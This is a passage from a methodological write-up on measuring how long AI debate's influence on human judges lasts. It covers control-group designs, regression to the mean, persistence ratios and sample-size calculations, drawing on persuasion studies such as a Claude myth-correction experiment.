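Neutral reading also keeps the time between the two ratings the same as for judges who read the debate. Control judges who read nothing give their ratings almost back to back, so they almost certainly still remember the first when they give the second.

An experiment in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) suggests a way to include a neutral-reading group without recruiting a separate one. Five groups each read a newspaper opinion piece on a different policy, such as a flat tax, and a sixth read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about all five policies. On each policy, the groups that had read about something else were indistinguishable from the group that had read nothing, so each could serve as a neutral-reading group for the others. In a debate study, each judge could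 likewise read a debate on one question and rate several questions, provided that the debate doesn't affect the judge's views on the other questions.

### A control group that moved

A neutral group's ratings can change a great deal without any persuasion. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Participants rated 16 such statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest.

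The researchers randomly assigned 125 people to each of three groups. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the participant's strongest belief over three rounds of conversation. Another read a textbook-style passage on the same subject. The neutral group chatted with the model about their health care system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. All three groups rated the statements again straight afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. These are the average ratings of the strongest belief among people who answered every time:

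| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective dialogue | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral dialogue | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed these data. They used a single statistical model that adjusts for initial belief and includes all 375 participants, even those who missed a later wave. The gap between corrective and neutral dialogue was 36.55 points straight afterwards and 20.77 points after two months. It therefore shrank by 15.78 points (95% confidence interval 8.93 to 22.63), and the reduction has two parts:

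15.78 = 6.01 (rebound in the treated group) + 9.77 (decline in the neutral group)

About 62% of the apparent fading happened because the neutral group came to believe its myths less, although nobody had argued against them.

A before-and-after comparison in the treated group alone would have made the improvement look more durable. In the table, belief fell by 38.9 points during the corrective dialogue and was still 34.1 points below its starting level two months later, so 88% of the improvement seems to have lasted. If we subtract the neutral group's changes over the same periods, the improvement is 35.1 points right after the dialogue and 20.3 points two months later, so 58% remains.

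The difference matters because the treated group's ratings would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Corbett and Tangen studied the statement that each person had rated highest, so we would expect some regression to the mean, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the neutral group's decline. In the pilot study, ratings of the same statement 10 days apart correlated at 0.733 on average. The neutral group's initial ratings averaged about 47 across all 16 statements. If we treat the correlation as the reliability, a rough estimate is that ratings of 89 would fall to 47 + 0.733 × (89 − 47), or about 78, which was the neutral group's rating after 10 days. The close match is partly luck, because people probably tended to choose myths that others also believed, and those statements would have averaged above 47. If they averaged 60 across all participants, the formula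 would predict 81.

Another explanation is that the survey made people suspicious of the myths, but the neutral group's average belief in the other 15 statements hardly changed (43.7 at the start and 42.7 after two months). Participants had to justify only their strongest belief, though, and this may have led some to doubt it or look it up.

Regression to the mean doesn't need time, so if it was the cause, it is odd that the neutral group fell by less than 4 points straight after the conversation. Possibly, people who had talked about cats for a few minutes remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, error included, while the corrective dialogue made people think about the statement afresh. If so, the treated group had already regressed by the first measurement after the conversation and the neutral group had not, so the initial gap of 36.55 points exaggerates the dialogue's effect.

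In the extreme case, where memory only postponed the whole 9.77-point decline, the true immediate effect would be 26.78 points. The 20.77 points that remained would be 78% of that effect, and only the 6.01-point rebound would be real fading. The data don't show how much of the decline memory postponed, but a neutral group can evidently make persistence look too low when its members remember their first answers.

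### A different comparison and the missing answers

The corrective dialogue had an advantage over the textbook passage of 9.77 points immediately afterwards and 8.21 points after two months. Corbett and Tangen described the two groups as converging because the difference was no longer statistically significant at two months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the advantage had shrunk by only 1.56 points, with a confidence interval from −5.13 to 8.24. Belief had rebounded by similar amounts in both groups. The data therefore don't show convergence, although they don't rule out a fairly large change.

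Using a textbook passage as the comparison helps someone choose between two ways to correct a myth, but it can't show how much of either correction lasted. If both had faded completely, the comparison would show only that neither was better any more. A study that compares debate with consultancy has the same limitation, so it still needs a group that hears no argument on the question.

The neutral group also lost the most people. After two months, 80% returned, compared with 92% of the textbook group and 88% of the corrective dialogue group (p = 0.018). Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues did not detect a relationship between people's beliefs before or straight after the intervention and whether they returned. Their main model assumes that the missing answers can be predicted from the recorded data, so they also tested how the results would change if that assumption were wrong.

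The researchers filled in the missing two-month ratings 40 times with plausible values, then raised or lowered them by up to 30 points, one group at a time. The neutral group was missing ratings from 25 of its 125 members, so raising those 25 ratings by 30 points raises the group's average by 6. The gap then shrinks by 9.6 points over the two months instead of 15.6, and the confidence interval still excludes zero, as it does in all 39 scenarios.

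The share of the shrinkage that came from the neutral group is less certain. It falls from 62% to 49% if the missing neutral participants' beliefs were 20 points stronger than predicted, and to 39% if they were 30 points stronger. For these estimates, the researchers let the filled-in two-month ratings fall outside the 0-to-100 scale, and 17% of them did. When the researchers kept the ratings within the scale, the share stayed between 53% and 64%.

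The researchers shifted one group at a time, so they did not test errors in opposite directions. If the missing neutral ratings were 30 points too low and the missing treated ratings 30 points too high, adding the two published shifts leaves a shrinkage of about 6 points, and the confidence interval would probably include zero. Errors that large are unlikely, but the conclusion that the gap shrank depends on ruling them out.

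### The late-verdict group

Judges in the late-verdict group read the debate at the first wave and give no verdict until the second:

effect of having already answered = D₂ − L₂ = 49 − 47 = 2

Both groups give a prior rating, read the same debate and wait through the same four weeks. The only planned difference is that the debate group gives a verdict straight after reading. Forgetting, news and curiosity about the debate therefore cancel, and the remaining 2 points are the total effect of giving the first verdict.

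Copying is only part of this total. Stating a verdict may also help judges remember the debate, or make them more inclined to look for supporting evidence afterwards. To separate these effects, researchers still need recall prompts and questions about whether judges searched for evidence.

The late-verdict group also gives a persistence ratio without the influence of a first verdict:

(L₂ − C₂) / (D₁ − C₁) = (47 − 45) / (55 − 45) = 0.20

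The late-verdict group has no immediate rating, so the denominator has to come from the debate group. Random assignment justifies the substitution, because the late-verdict group would also have averaged about 55 if the researchers had asked for an immediate rating. Without those ratings, the researchers can't count flips in the late-verdict group.

Late-verdict judges can still copy their prior rating, which pulls their average back toward 45. If a quarter of them did so, the group would average 46.5 and the ratio would be 15%. The debate group may copy its prior rating less because it has a more recent answer to remember, in which case D₂ − L₂ would overstate the effect of the first verdict. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the prior rating in both groups, though they lose some precision.

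This comparison needs large groups to be precise. A study would need about 1,600 judges per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, or a little over 700 per group if the researchers can adjust for the prior rating. Both groups should get the same instructions before they read, because judges who expect to give a verdict may read more carefully.

In some of his experiments, Coppock used a simpler check for memory effects, randomizing whether the answer options ran across or down the screen at the follow-up. The layout made a negligible difference. This test is much weaker than a late-verdict group, because someone who remembers supporting a policy can find the matching answer in either layout.

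### Reading the debate only at the second wave

The late-reading group gives a prior rating at the first wave but doesn't read the debate until the second, and gives its verdict immediately afterwards. It provides two comparisons:

D₂ − R₂ = 49 − 55 = −6

L₂ − R₂ = 47 − 55 = −8

Everyone in these comparisons has read the debate and answers at the same time of year, after the same news events. The second comparison better estimates how much the debate's influence fades over four weeks, because neither group gave an earlier verdict after reading. The first comparison understates the fading by 2 points, because having already answered raises the debate group's average by that amount.

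A late-reading group is most useful when events might have changed how persuasive the debate is. In the earlier example of the convincing documentary, the lasting difference shrank from 4 points to 2, although the judges had forgotten no more of the debate. Suppose that judges who read the debate after the documentary move by only 5 points instead of 10. The researchers can then divide by the effect that the debate has at the second wave:

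(D₂ − C₂) / (R₂ − C₂) = 2 / 5 = 0.40

The debate group kept 40% of the influence that the debate would have had on new readers that week. Comparing this with the ordinary ratio of 20% shows that the documentary weakened the debate's arguments rather than making judges forget them faster.

The control groups don't remove every confound. Four weeks of news may have a different effect on people who have read the debate than on people who haven't, for instance if it contradicts a claim that only the first group remembers. The late-reading group also has a longer second session than the others, so more of its members may give up partway through.

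To save money, researchers could use the no-debate control group for both purposes, by asking its judges for their delayed verdicts and then showing them the debate. But those judges would have committed to an answer a minute before reading the arguments, which might change how they respond.

### Does a prior rating change the response?

The same worry applies to the prior rating in the running example. A judge who has just rated an answer at 30 may resist the debate to look consistent. Or the rating may make the judge think about the question, read more attentively and respond more strongly. In either case, the measured effect would not apply to people who read a debate without rating anything first.

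The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that tests for this with four groups. Half of the participants give a prior rating and half don't, and within each half, a random half receive the treatment. Suppose the first verdicts average:

| | Debate | No debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior rating | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| No prior rating | 57 | 45 | 12 |

The prior rating reduced the effect of the debate by 2 points. The researchers need the lower row to detect this, because both of their other groups gave prior ratings. They need all four groups to distinguish a prior rating that changes the response to the debate from one that simply shifts everyone's later ratings.

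The design needs a large sample. About 70 judges in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the debate's 10-point effect. Having the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference between the two effects would take about 3,500 judges in each of the four groups.

Existing experiments suggest that the distortion is usually small. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six studies that compared survey experiments with and without repeated measurement of the same opinion. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeated measurement was substantially more precise. In the running example, adjusting for the prior rating halves the number of judges needed to measure the immediate effect.

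Many political scientists changed their practice in response. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw objected in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* that the change rested on that one paper. A large partial replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, varied the design of six classic experiments in three samples totalling 13,163 American adults. As its title suggests, it favours repeated measurement in most cases.

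This is good evidence for including a prior rating when measuring an immediate effect, but it is less relevant to the delayed verdict. Ordinary survey experiments ask for an opinion on a policy and show people a short text, while a debate judge decides a factual question and may feel more committed to the answer.

The persistence ratio also stays the same if the prior rating reduces the immediate and delayed effects in the same proportion. But a judge remembers the prior rating best on the first day. If the prior rating reduces the immediate effect from 12 points to 10 but has no influence four weeks later, when 4.8 points remain, the ratio will be 48% instead of 40%.

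Solomon's idea also applies to the first verdict. The comparison between D₂ and L₂ assumes that, without a debate, answering the question once more would not change anyone's rating. To test this, researchers can add a group that gives a prior rating, reads nothing, and is not questioned again until the second wave. If its average rating differs from the no-debate control's, answering again changes ratings by itself, and researchers can subtract that change from the 2 points.

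### Problems with the persistence ratio

Researchers will probably want to divide the delayed difference between groups by the immediate one, whichever control group they choose. Coppock defines persistence as this ratio and measures it in 18 panel experiments, mostly replications of published studies, with a follow-up after about 10 days. On average, 44% of the effect remained, but the ratios for individual experiments ranged from −6% to 99%. The 99% estimate had a standard error of 114 percentage points. It came from an experiment that asked people how close they felt to their own ethnic group or to other Americans before asking about taxes for education.

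A small immediate effect, like the one Lin and colleagues found for candidate preference, makes the ratio very unstable. With 400 judges in each group of the running example, the standard error of the immediate difference is 1.5 points. If the measured difference is 3 points and 1.2 remain, the ratio is still 40%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1,500% to 116%. If the immediate difference is not statistically significant, the interval has no finite limit at one or both ends, because the ratio's denominator could be zero.

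A proper interval must account for the errors in both differences and how those errors are related. With the original effect of 10 points, treating the immediate difference as exact gives an interval from 12% to 68%. Fieller's method, a standard formula for the ratio of two uncertain quantities, gives 15% to 59%. This interval is narrower because the same judges supply both ratings. If the debate group happens to contain too many judges who already favoured the answer, both differences will be too large, and the errors will partly cancel in the ratio. If new judges supplied the delayed ratings, this cancellation would disappear and the interval would run from 12% to 76%.

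Coppock uses the bootstrap instead. This method randomly resamples the study's participants many times, recalculates the ratio each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Each sample keeps a person's two ratings together, so the method accounts for the relationship between the errors. Samples in which the immediate effect is close to zero can produce absurd ratios, so he discards the most extreme 1% before calculating standard errors. This makes the standard errors more manageable, but a ratio with a small denominator is still uninformative, so in such cases it's better to report the two differences in points.

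The immediate effect can also be inflated. Coppock mentions that people may give the answer they think the researchers want, and feel less pressure to do so later. If 3 of the debate's 10 points came from such pressure, the debate itself moved judges by 7 points. If 4 of those 7 remain at the second wave, the true ratio is 57% and the measured one is 40%. A neutral-reading group wouldn't reveal this, because judges who read a debate on another subject can't tell from it which answer the researchers want.

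Even a ratio of 100% doesn't mean that anyone's initial change lasted. In Coppock's example, half of the participants show a one-point change only at first and the other half show one only later, so the average effect is the same both times.

### Selection that a control group cannot undo

Subtracting a control group's average change doesn't remove regression to the mean if researchers select debate judges by their first verdicts. For example, judges who first rated the answer 80 may be expected to fall 5 points through regression alone. An unselected control group stays at an average of 45, so the subtraction leaves those 5 points in the result, where they look like the debate's effect fading.

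Applying the same cut-off to the control group doesn't solve this. The control group has a lower average and lower reliability than the debate group, so control ratings of 80 will fall further, to 45 + 0.75 × (80 − 45), or about 71. Researchers who subtracted one group's fall from the other's would conclude that the debate's effect had grown by nearly 4 points. The two sets of judges are also different kinds of people, since the control judges reached 80 without hearing the debate.

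Researchers have to select judges before randomly assigning them to groups. For example, they might select judges whose prior rating was 80 and then randomize. If the judges don't remember their prior ratings, the control group averages about 71 at both later measurements, while the debate group averages about 81 and then 75. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so the difference between them is 10 points at first and 4 later, which gives the correct ratio of 40%. A before-and-after comparison of the debate group would have put the debate's initial effect at about one point.

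Corbett and Tangen chose each person's strongest belief before assigning anyone to a group, so their neutral group can correct for regression to the mean once its members no longer remember their ratings. Researchers can also safely select whole experiments for their large effects if they measure those effects again on new participants. Coppock selected several studies this way and measured both the immediate and the delayed effect on new participants, so luck in the original studies could not inflate the immediate effects he used as denominators.

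Judges drop out after random assignment, so researchers can't control the loss in the same way. If the judges who return would have rated the answer 2 points higher than their full group in both the debate and control groups, the bias cancels. If this happens only in the debate group, 2 points of a 4-point delayed difference are bias. Coppock assumes that whether a person returns doesn't depend on their group, and calculates both effects from those who did return. Under that assumption the comparison is fair, but it applies only to people who come back. The assumption would be hard to defend in a study like Corbett and Tangen's, where the neutral group lost a fifth of its members and the textbook group less than a tenth.

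## Choosing and combining remedies in one study

No single remedy addresses all five confounds, and some fix one but make another worse. In the table, "control groups" means the no-debate control unless a cell names another group.

| Confound | Fresh transcripts | Recall prompts after the verdict | Control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary error | Makes worse: debates differ in strength | Does nothing: ratings stay as noisy | Only detects: shows how much ratings move without a debate |
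| Regression to the mean | Does nothing: errors in the first ratings still disappear | Does nothing: selection stays the same | Removes, if researchers select judges before assigning them |
| Memory of the first verdict | Reduces: judges have new arguments to weigh | Only detects: shows how many judges could be copying | Removes, with a late-verdict group; a no-debate control does nothing |
| Loss of judges | Makes worse: the session takes longer | Does nothing: absent judges don't answer | Only detects: researchers can compare who returns |
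| News, searching and conversation | Does nothing: judges keep what they learned | Does nothing: this needs separate questions | Reduces: subtracts shared news but not searching that the debate caused |

### The main trade-offs

A fresh transcript and a late-verdict group both help with memory confounds. The transcript needs no extra group but changes what the delayed verdict measures. The late-verdict group avoids this change, but it requires an extra group of judges and can't show flips.

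Waiting longer also weakens judges' memory, but the debate's effect shrinks in the meantime, so more judges are needed to detect it. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the effect is 4 points after four weeks and 2 points after four months, the longer study needs four times as many judges.

None of the remedies in the table keeps judges from dropping out, so a large share of the budget should go to reminders and payments. Raising the return rate from 80% to 90% reduces the number of recruits needed by only a ninth, but it halves the gap between the worst-case bounds on a yes-or-no verdict, from 40 percentage points to 20.

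Recall prompts take a minute and do little harm at the end of the last session, so almost every study should include them.

### A combined design

Suppose researchers randomly assign judges to a debate group, a no-debate control or a late-verdict group. Four weeks later, they randomly assign the returning judges in each group to question-only or fresh-transcript re-judging. This makes six arms, or sets of judges who get the same treatment throughout. The averages below again assume that memory of the first verdict adds 2 points and that judges give equal weight to their existing view and the fresh transcript.

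| Group | First session | Delayed average, question only | Delayed average, fresh transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (D) | Reads the debate, gives a first verdict | 49 | 57 |
| No-debate control (C) | Answers twice, reads no debate on the question | 45 | 55 |
| Late verdict (L) | Reads the debate, gives no verdict | 47 | 56 |

The study's size and main claim depend on its primary contrast, the delayed difference of 4 points between debate judges and control judges, who saw only the question. The late-verdict group shows how much of this difference depends on having given a first verdict. In the fresh-transcript arms, the difference between debate and control judges is 2 points, which is the effect of the first debate that remains after everyone has read another.

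The order of questions matters in both sessions. In the first, judges agree to take part twice, report their background and interests, and give a prior rating before the researchers assign them to groups. The second session runs as follows:

1. Judges in the fresh-transcript arms read the new debate.
2. Every judge gives the delayed verdict.
3. Judges say what they have read, looked up or discussed.
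4. Judges pick out the debate they read from a list that includes decoys.
5. Judges say which answer they chose last time, or that they don't know.

The researchers should send every judge the same invitation and assign the transcripts only when a judge opens the second session. Otherwise some judges in the fresh-transcript arms could skip the session because they expect more reading. Some may still quit partway through the transcript, so the researchers need to record those dropouts separately.

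### How many judges the study needs

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, set out the standard formula for comparing two group averages:

judges per arm = 2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With a rating variance of 500 and an effect of 4 points, the formula gives about 490 returning judges per arm. If 80% return, the researchers must recruit about 610. The variance of 500 is cautious because it is the variance of the first verdicts. If each judge keeps 40% of the change the debate produced, delayed ratings will be less spread out, and about 400 returning judges per arm will be enough.

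The assumed effect matters much more. Four points is 40% of the immediate effect, in line with the one-month result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. If only 14% remained, as Hackenburg and colleagues found after 5 to 10 months, the effect would be 1.4 points and the study would need about 4,000 returning judges per arm.

Studies of the usual size are too small to reliably detect a 4-point delayed effect. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants across ten cells, assuming a medium-sized effect, and ended up with about 90 judges reading each kind of debate. That is reasonable for an immediate effect, but with 90 returning judges per arm, the chance of detecting that delayed effect is about 22%. Teng and colleagues needed only 35 participants for some of their tests because they compared each person's persuaded and control scenarios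 and assumed an effect of half a standard deviation. The 4-point effect in the running example is less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Detecting that the effect has fallen is much cheaper. Subtracting each judge's first rating from the delayed one leaves only momentary error, with a variance of 2 × 100 = 200. To detect a 6-point fall relative to the control group, the study needs

2 × 200 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 6² ≈ 88 returning judges per arm

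This assumes that every judge's view fades by the same amount. If the amount varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number rises to about 109.

A study large enough to detect a fall in the effect may still be too small to measure what remains. With 88 judges per arm, a study would probably find a significant fall, but its estimate of the remaining effect would be 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 11. Because that interval includes zero, the researchers might report, without good evidence, that the effect had disappeared.

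### Adjusting for the prior rating

Judges' prior ratings predict much of the variation in their delayed ratings, and a regression can remove that variation. If the correlation between the two ratings is r, this adjustment multiplies the number of judges required per arm by 1 − r². In the running example r is about 0.67, so the number for the primary contrast drops from 490 to about 270. Six arms of 270 require about 2,000 recruits at an 80% return rate.

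Subtracting the prior rating is less efficient. According to Walters and colleagues, it multiplies the number by 2 − 2r, which gives about 320 here. With a correlation below 0.5, subtracting is worse than ignoring the prior rating. Subtraction also assumes that both ratings measure the same thing, which is doubtful if judges gave the second after a fresh transcript. In a post for the World Bank, the economist David McKenzie recommends regression adjustment when the form of measurement changes between waves.

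The researchers need an estimate of the correlation to plan the study. Walters and colleagues collected 464 correlations between patients' first and later reports of their own health, from 20 medical trials with follow-ups between one week and two years. The average was 0.50, which would reduce the number of judges needed by a quarter instead of nearly half. The correlation fell by only 0.003 for each extra month. Health reports are only a loose guide to debate ratings, and the middle half of the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.60. The researchers should therefore plan with a lower correlation than they hope for.

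A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In one of these trials, on shoulder pain, the investigators first planned for 91 patients per group. They cut this to 34 after a pilot with 24 people suggested a standard deviation of about 17 instead of 24, and a correlation of 0.5. With so few people in the pilot, the true standard deviation could have been anywhere from about 13 to 24.

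Detecting the fall still requires 88 judges after adjustment for the prior rating, because the subtraction has already removed each judge's stable opinion.

### What extra waves add

Researchers can also measure more often. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, argues that one measurement before and one after an experiment suits outcomes that are stable and precisely measured. For noisy outcomes, such as the profits of small businesses, he recommends several measurements at fairly short intervals to average out the noise.

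Ratings with a reliability of 0.8 are closer to stable ratings. The table shows how many returning judges each arm needs if errors are independent across waves.

| Ratings that the researchers use | To detect 4 points remaining | To detect a fall of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| One delayed, no adjustment | 490 | 88 |
| One delayed, adjusted for one prior | 270 | 88 |
| One delayed, adjusted for two priors | 240 | 88 |
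| Two delayed, adjusted for one prior | 220 | 66 |
| Two delayed, adjusted for two priors | 190 | 66 |

A second delayed wave therefore saves about 50 judges per arm on the primary contrast, but every remaining judge must return once more. The extra wave saves money only if recruiting a judge and running the first session costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a delayed session. That is possible when the first session includes a debate and the later ones take two minutes.

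Repetition helps yes-or-no verdicts more than ratings, because verdicts are noisier. In the hate speech task, repeated labels from the same annotator had a kappa of about 0.5. At a correlation of that size, averaging two delayed verdicts reduces the required sample size by 25%, compared with 10% for ratings before any adjustment.

The second delayed wave should come soon after the first. Suppose 4 points of the effect remain after four weeks and 3 after eight. Averaging the two waves gives an effect of 3.5 points, which takes about 290 judges per arm to detect, compared with 270 for the four-week wave alone. An eight-week wave can still show how the effect fades, but the researchers would then analyse it separately. Each extra wave also gives judges another answer to remember.

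Asking more than one question in the same session is cheaper than running a second delayed wave. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) finds that practices such as surveying people beforehand and combining several outcome questions save the most money when used together. If judges answered two differently worded questions about the same claim, and the errors were independent, the average would be as precise as the average of two delayed waves. But answers given a minute apart probably share some error. If they share half of it, the study needs about 245 judges per arm.

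McKenzie's basic formula assumes that any two waves are equally correlated. When the correlations differ, he advises using their average, according to the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, tested the basic formula on simulated data in which the correlation weakened with time. With one wave before and one after the treatment, the formula overestimated the number of participants needed. With more than ten waves on each side and strong correlation between neighbouring waves, studies planned with the formula for 80% power had less than 32%. They also found that using the average correlation worked with one wave on each side but not in longer studies.

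Even with only three waves, averaging the correlations between ratings can make a debate study too small. In the running example, the two delayed ratings correlate with each other at 0.8, but each correlates with the prior rating at only 0.67. Using the average of the three correlations gives 170 judges per arm instead of 220, and a study with 170 per arm would have about a 69% chance of detecting the effect.

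Burlig and colleagues recommend simulation for studies that adjust for a baseline. Researchers simulate thousands of data sets with the fading, copying and dropout they expect, analyse each one as they plan to analyse the real data, and count how often they detect the effect. This takes an afternoon and also exposes mistakes in the analysis plan.

### More than one debate

All of these numbers come from one debate on one question, and judges' accuracy can vary widely with the material. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges who explained their verdicts on the story "Our Quarterback Is Missing" were correct, while accuracy was lowest on two other stories.

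If the effects of debates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and 40% of each effect lasts, the delayed effects vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about debates in general have to allow for this variation. It lowers an 80% chance of detecting the average delayed effect to about 46% if the study uses only one debate, and to about 74% if the same judges are spread over eight debates on different questions. Carro and colleagues balanced their judges across ten topics and randomly assigned the specific question within each, which would also suit a delayed study.

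### A version for a small budget

A cheaper study can use two unrelated questions, say one on supersonic aircraft and one on mirror life. Every judge rates both, reads a debate on one chosen at random, and rates both again straight afterwards and four weeks later. Each judge is then in the debate group for one question and the control group for the other. In the four-week session, all judges see only the questions when they rate them, and the recall prompts come last.

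This design needs about 340 recruits in total, of whom about 270 return, to detect an average delayed effect of 4 points across the two questions if the analysis adjusts for prior ratings. The calculation assumes that judges' ratings of one question are unrelated to their ratings of the other.

Without a late-verdict group, the study can't show that the debate's own influence lasted. If 4 points remain, some or all of them could come from copying, and the recall prompts can't show how many. The study also can't show whether the verdict would stay the same after a second debate.

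Researchers who care more about lasting belief than about flips could instead leave out the first verdict. Judges would then have no earlier verdict to copy, so the researchers could measure the debate's influence after four weeks, but they couldn't tell how far that influence had fallen.

### What to settle before collecting data

Researchers should preregister the study by publishing a dated plan before they see any results, because several decisions can change the conclusion if made later.

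A four-week interval needs a window, such as 26 to 32 days, and a rule for judges who answer later, say on day 45. It is sensible to keep late answers in the main analysis and then repeat the analysis without them. Some judges will remember their first verdict after four weeks, but the late-verdict group makes that interval defensible. Without that group, the case for waiting four months is stronger.

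**Exclusions.** Attention checks should come before random assignment, because a check that only the debate group takes would remove inattentive judges from that group alone. Researchers should never exclude judges for searching or for remembering. They also need to recruit enough people to allow for exclusions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* went from 2,361 people to 1,992 in one study and from 1,555 to 1,216 in the other after preregistered checks, screening and dropout, all within a single session. If a debate study loses 15% of its recruits in the first session and 20% of the rest before the second, it needs about 720 recruits to end up with 490 returning judges.

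**Missing judges.** The plan should name one main method, such as reweighting by the prior rating, the first verdict and the judge's background, and commit to reporting bounds whatever the return rates are. Some trials instead fill in a missing answer with the person's initial one. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) did this for 45 people who dropped out before the final questions, as a check on its main result, and the estimates hardly changed. The method is cautious for an immediate effect, because it assumes the treatment had no effect on the people who left.

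In a study of fading, the same method assumes in advance how much the effect has faded wherever data are missing. Suppose a fifth of each group is missing and the debate's true delayed effect is 4 points for everyone. Filling the gaps with prior ratings lowers the measured effect to 3.2 points and the persistence ratio to 32%. Filling them with first verdicts raises the effect to 5.2 points and the ratio to 52%.

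**What counts as decay or persistence.** A non-significant fall doesn't show that the effect lasted, so the researchers have to decide how large a fall would matter. Suppose they choose 3 points, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the fall in the difference between debate and control groups:

- Decay: the whole interval is above 3 points.
- Persistence: the whole interval is below 3 points, and the delayed difference is clearly above zero.
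- Undecided: any other result.

The delayed difference needs its own condition because if a debate moved judges by only 2 points, its whole effect could disappear without a 3-point fall. Copying can also hide a fall, so the researchers should repeat the calculation with the late-verdict group's average in place of the debate group's. If the new estimate is above 3 points, they should report the result as undecided, even if the effect appears to have persisted.

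This rule requires more judges than a test for any fall. With 88 judges per arm and an observed fall of 6 points, the interval runs from about 2 to 10, and the result is undecided. The study needs about 350 returning judges per arm to have an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion when the true fall is 6 points. The same number gives an 80% chance of confirming persistence when the true fall is zero. The six-arm study would therefore need about 2,600 recruits. A finding of decay under this rule doesn't mean that nothing remains, so the researchers should report the primary contrast alongside it.
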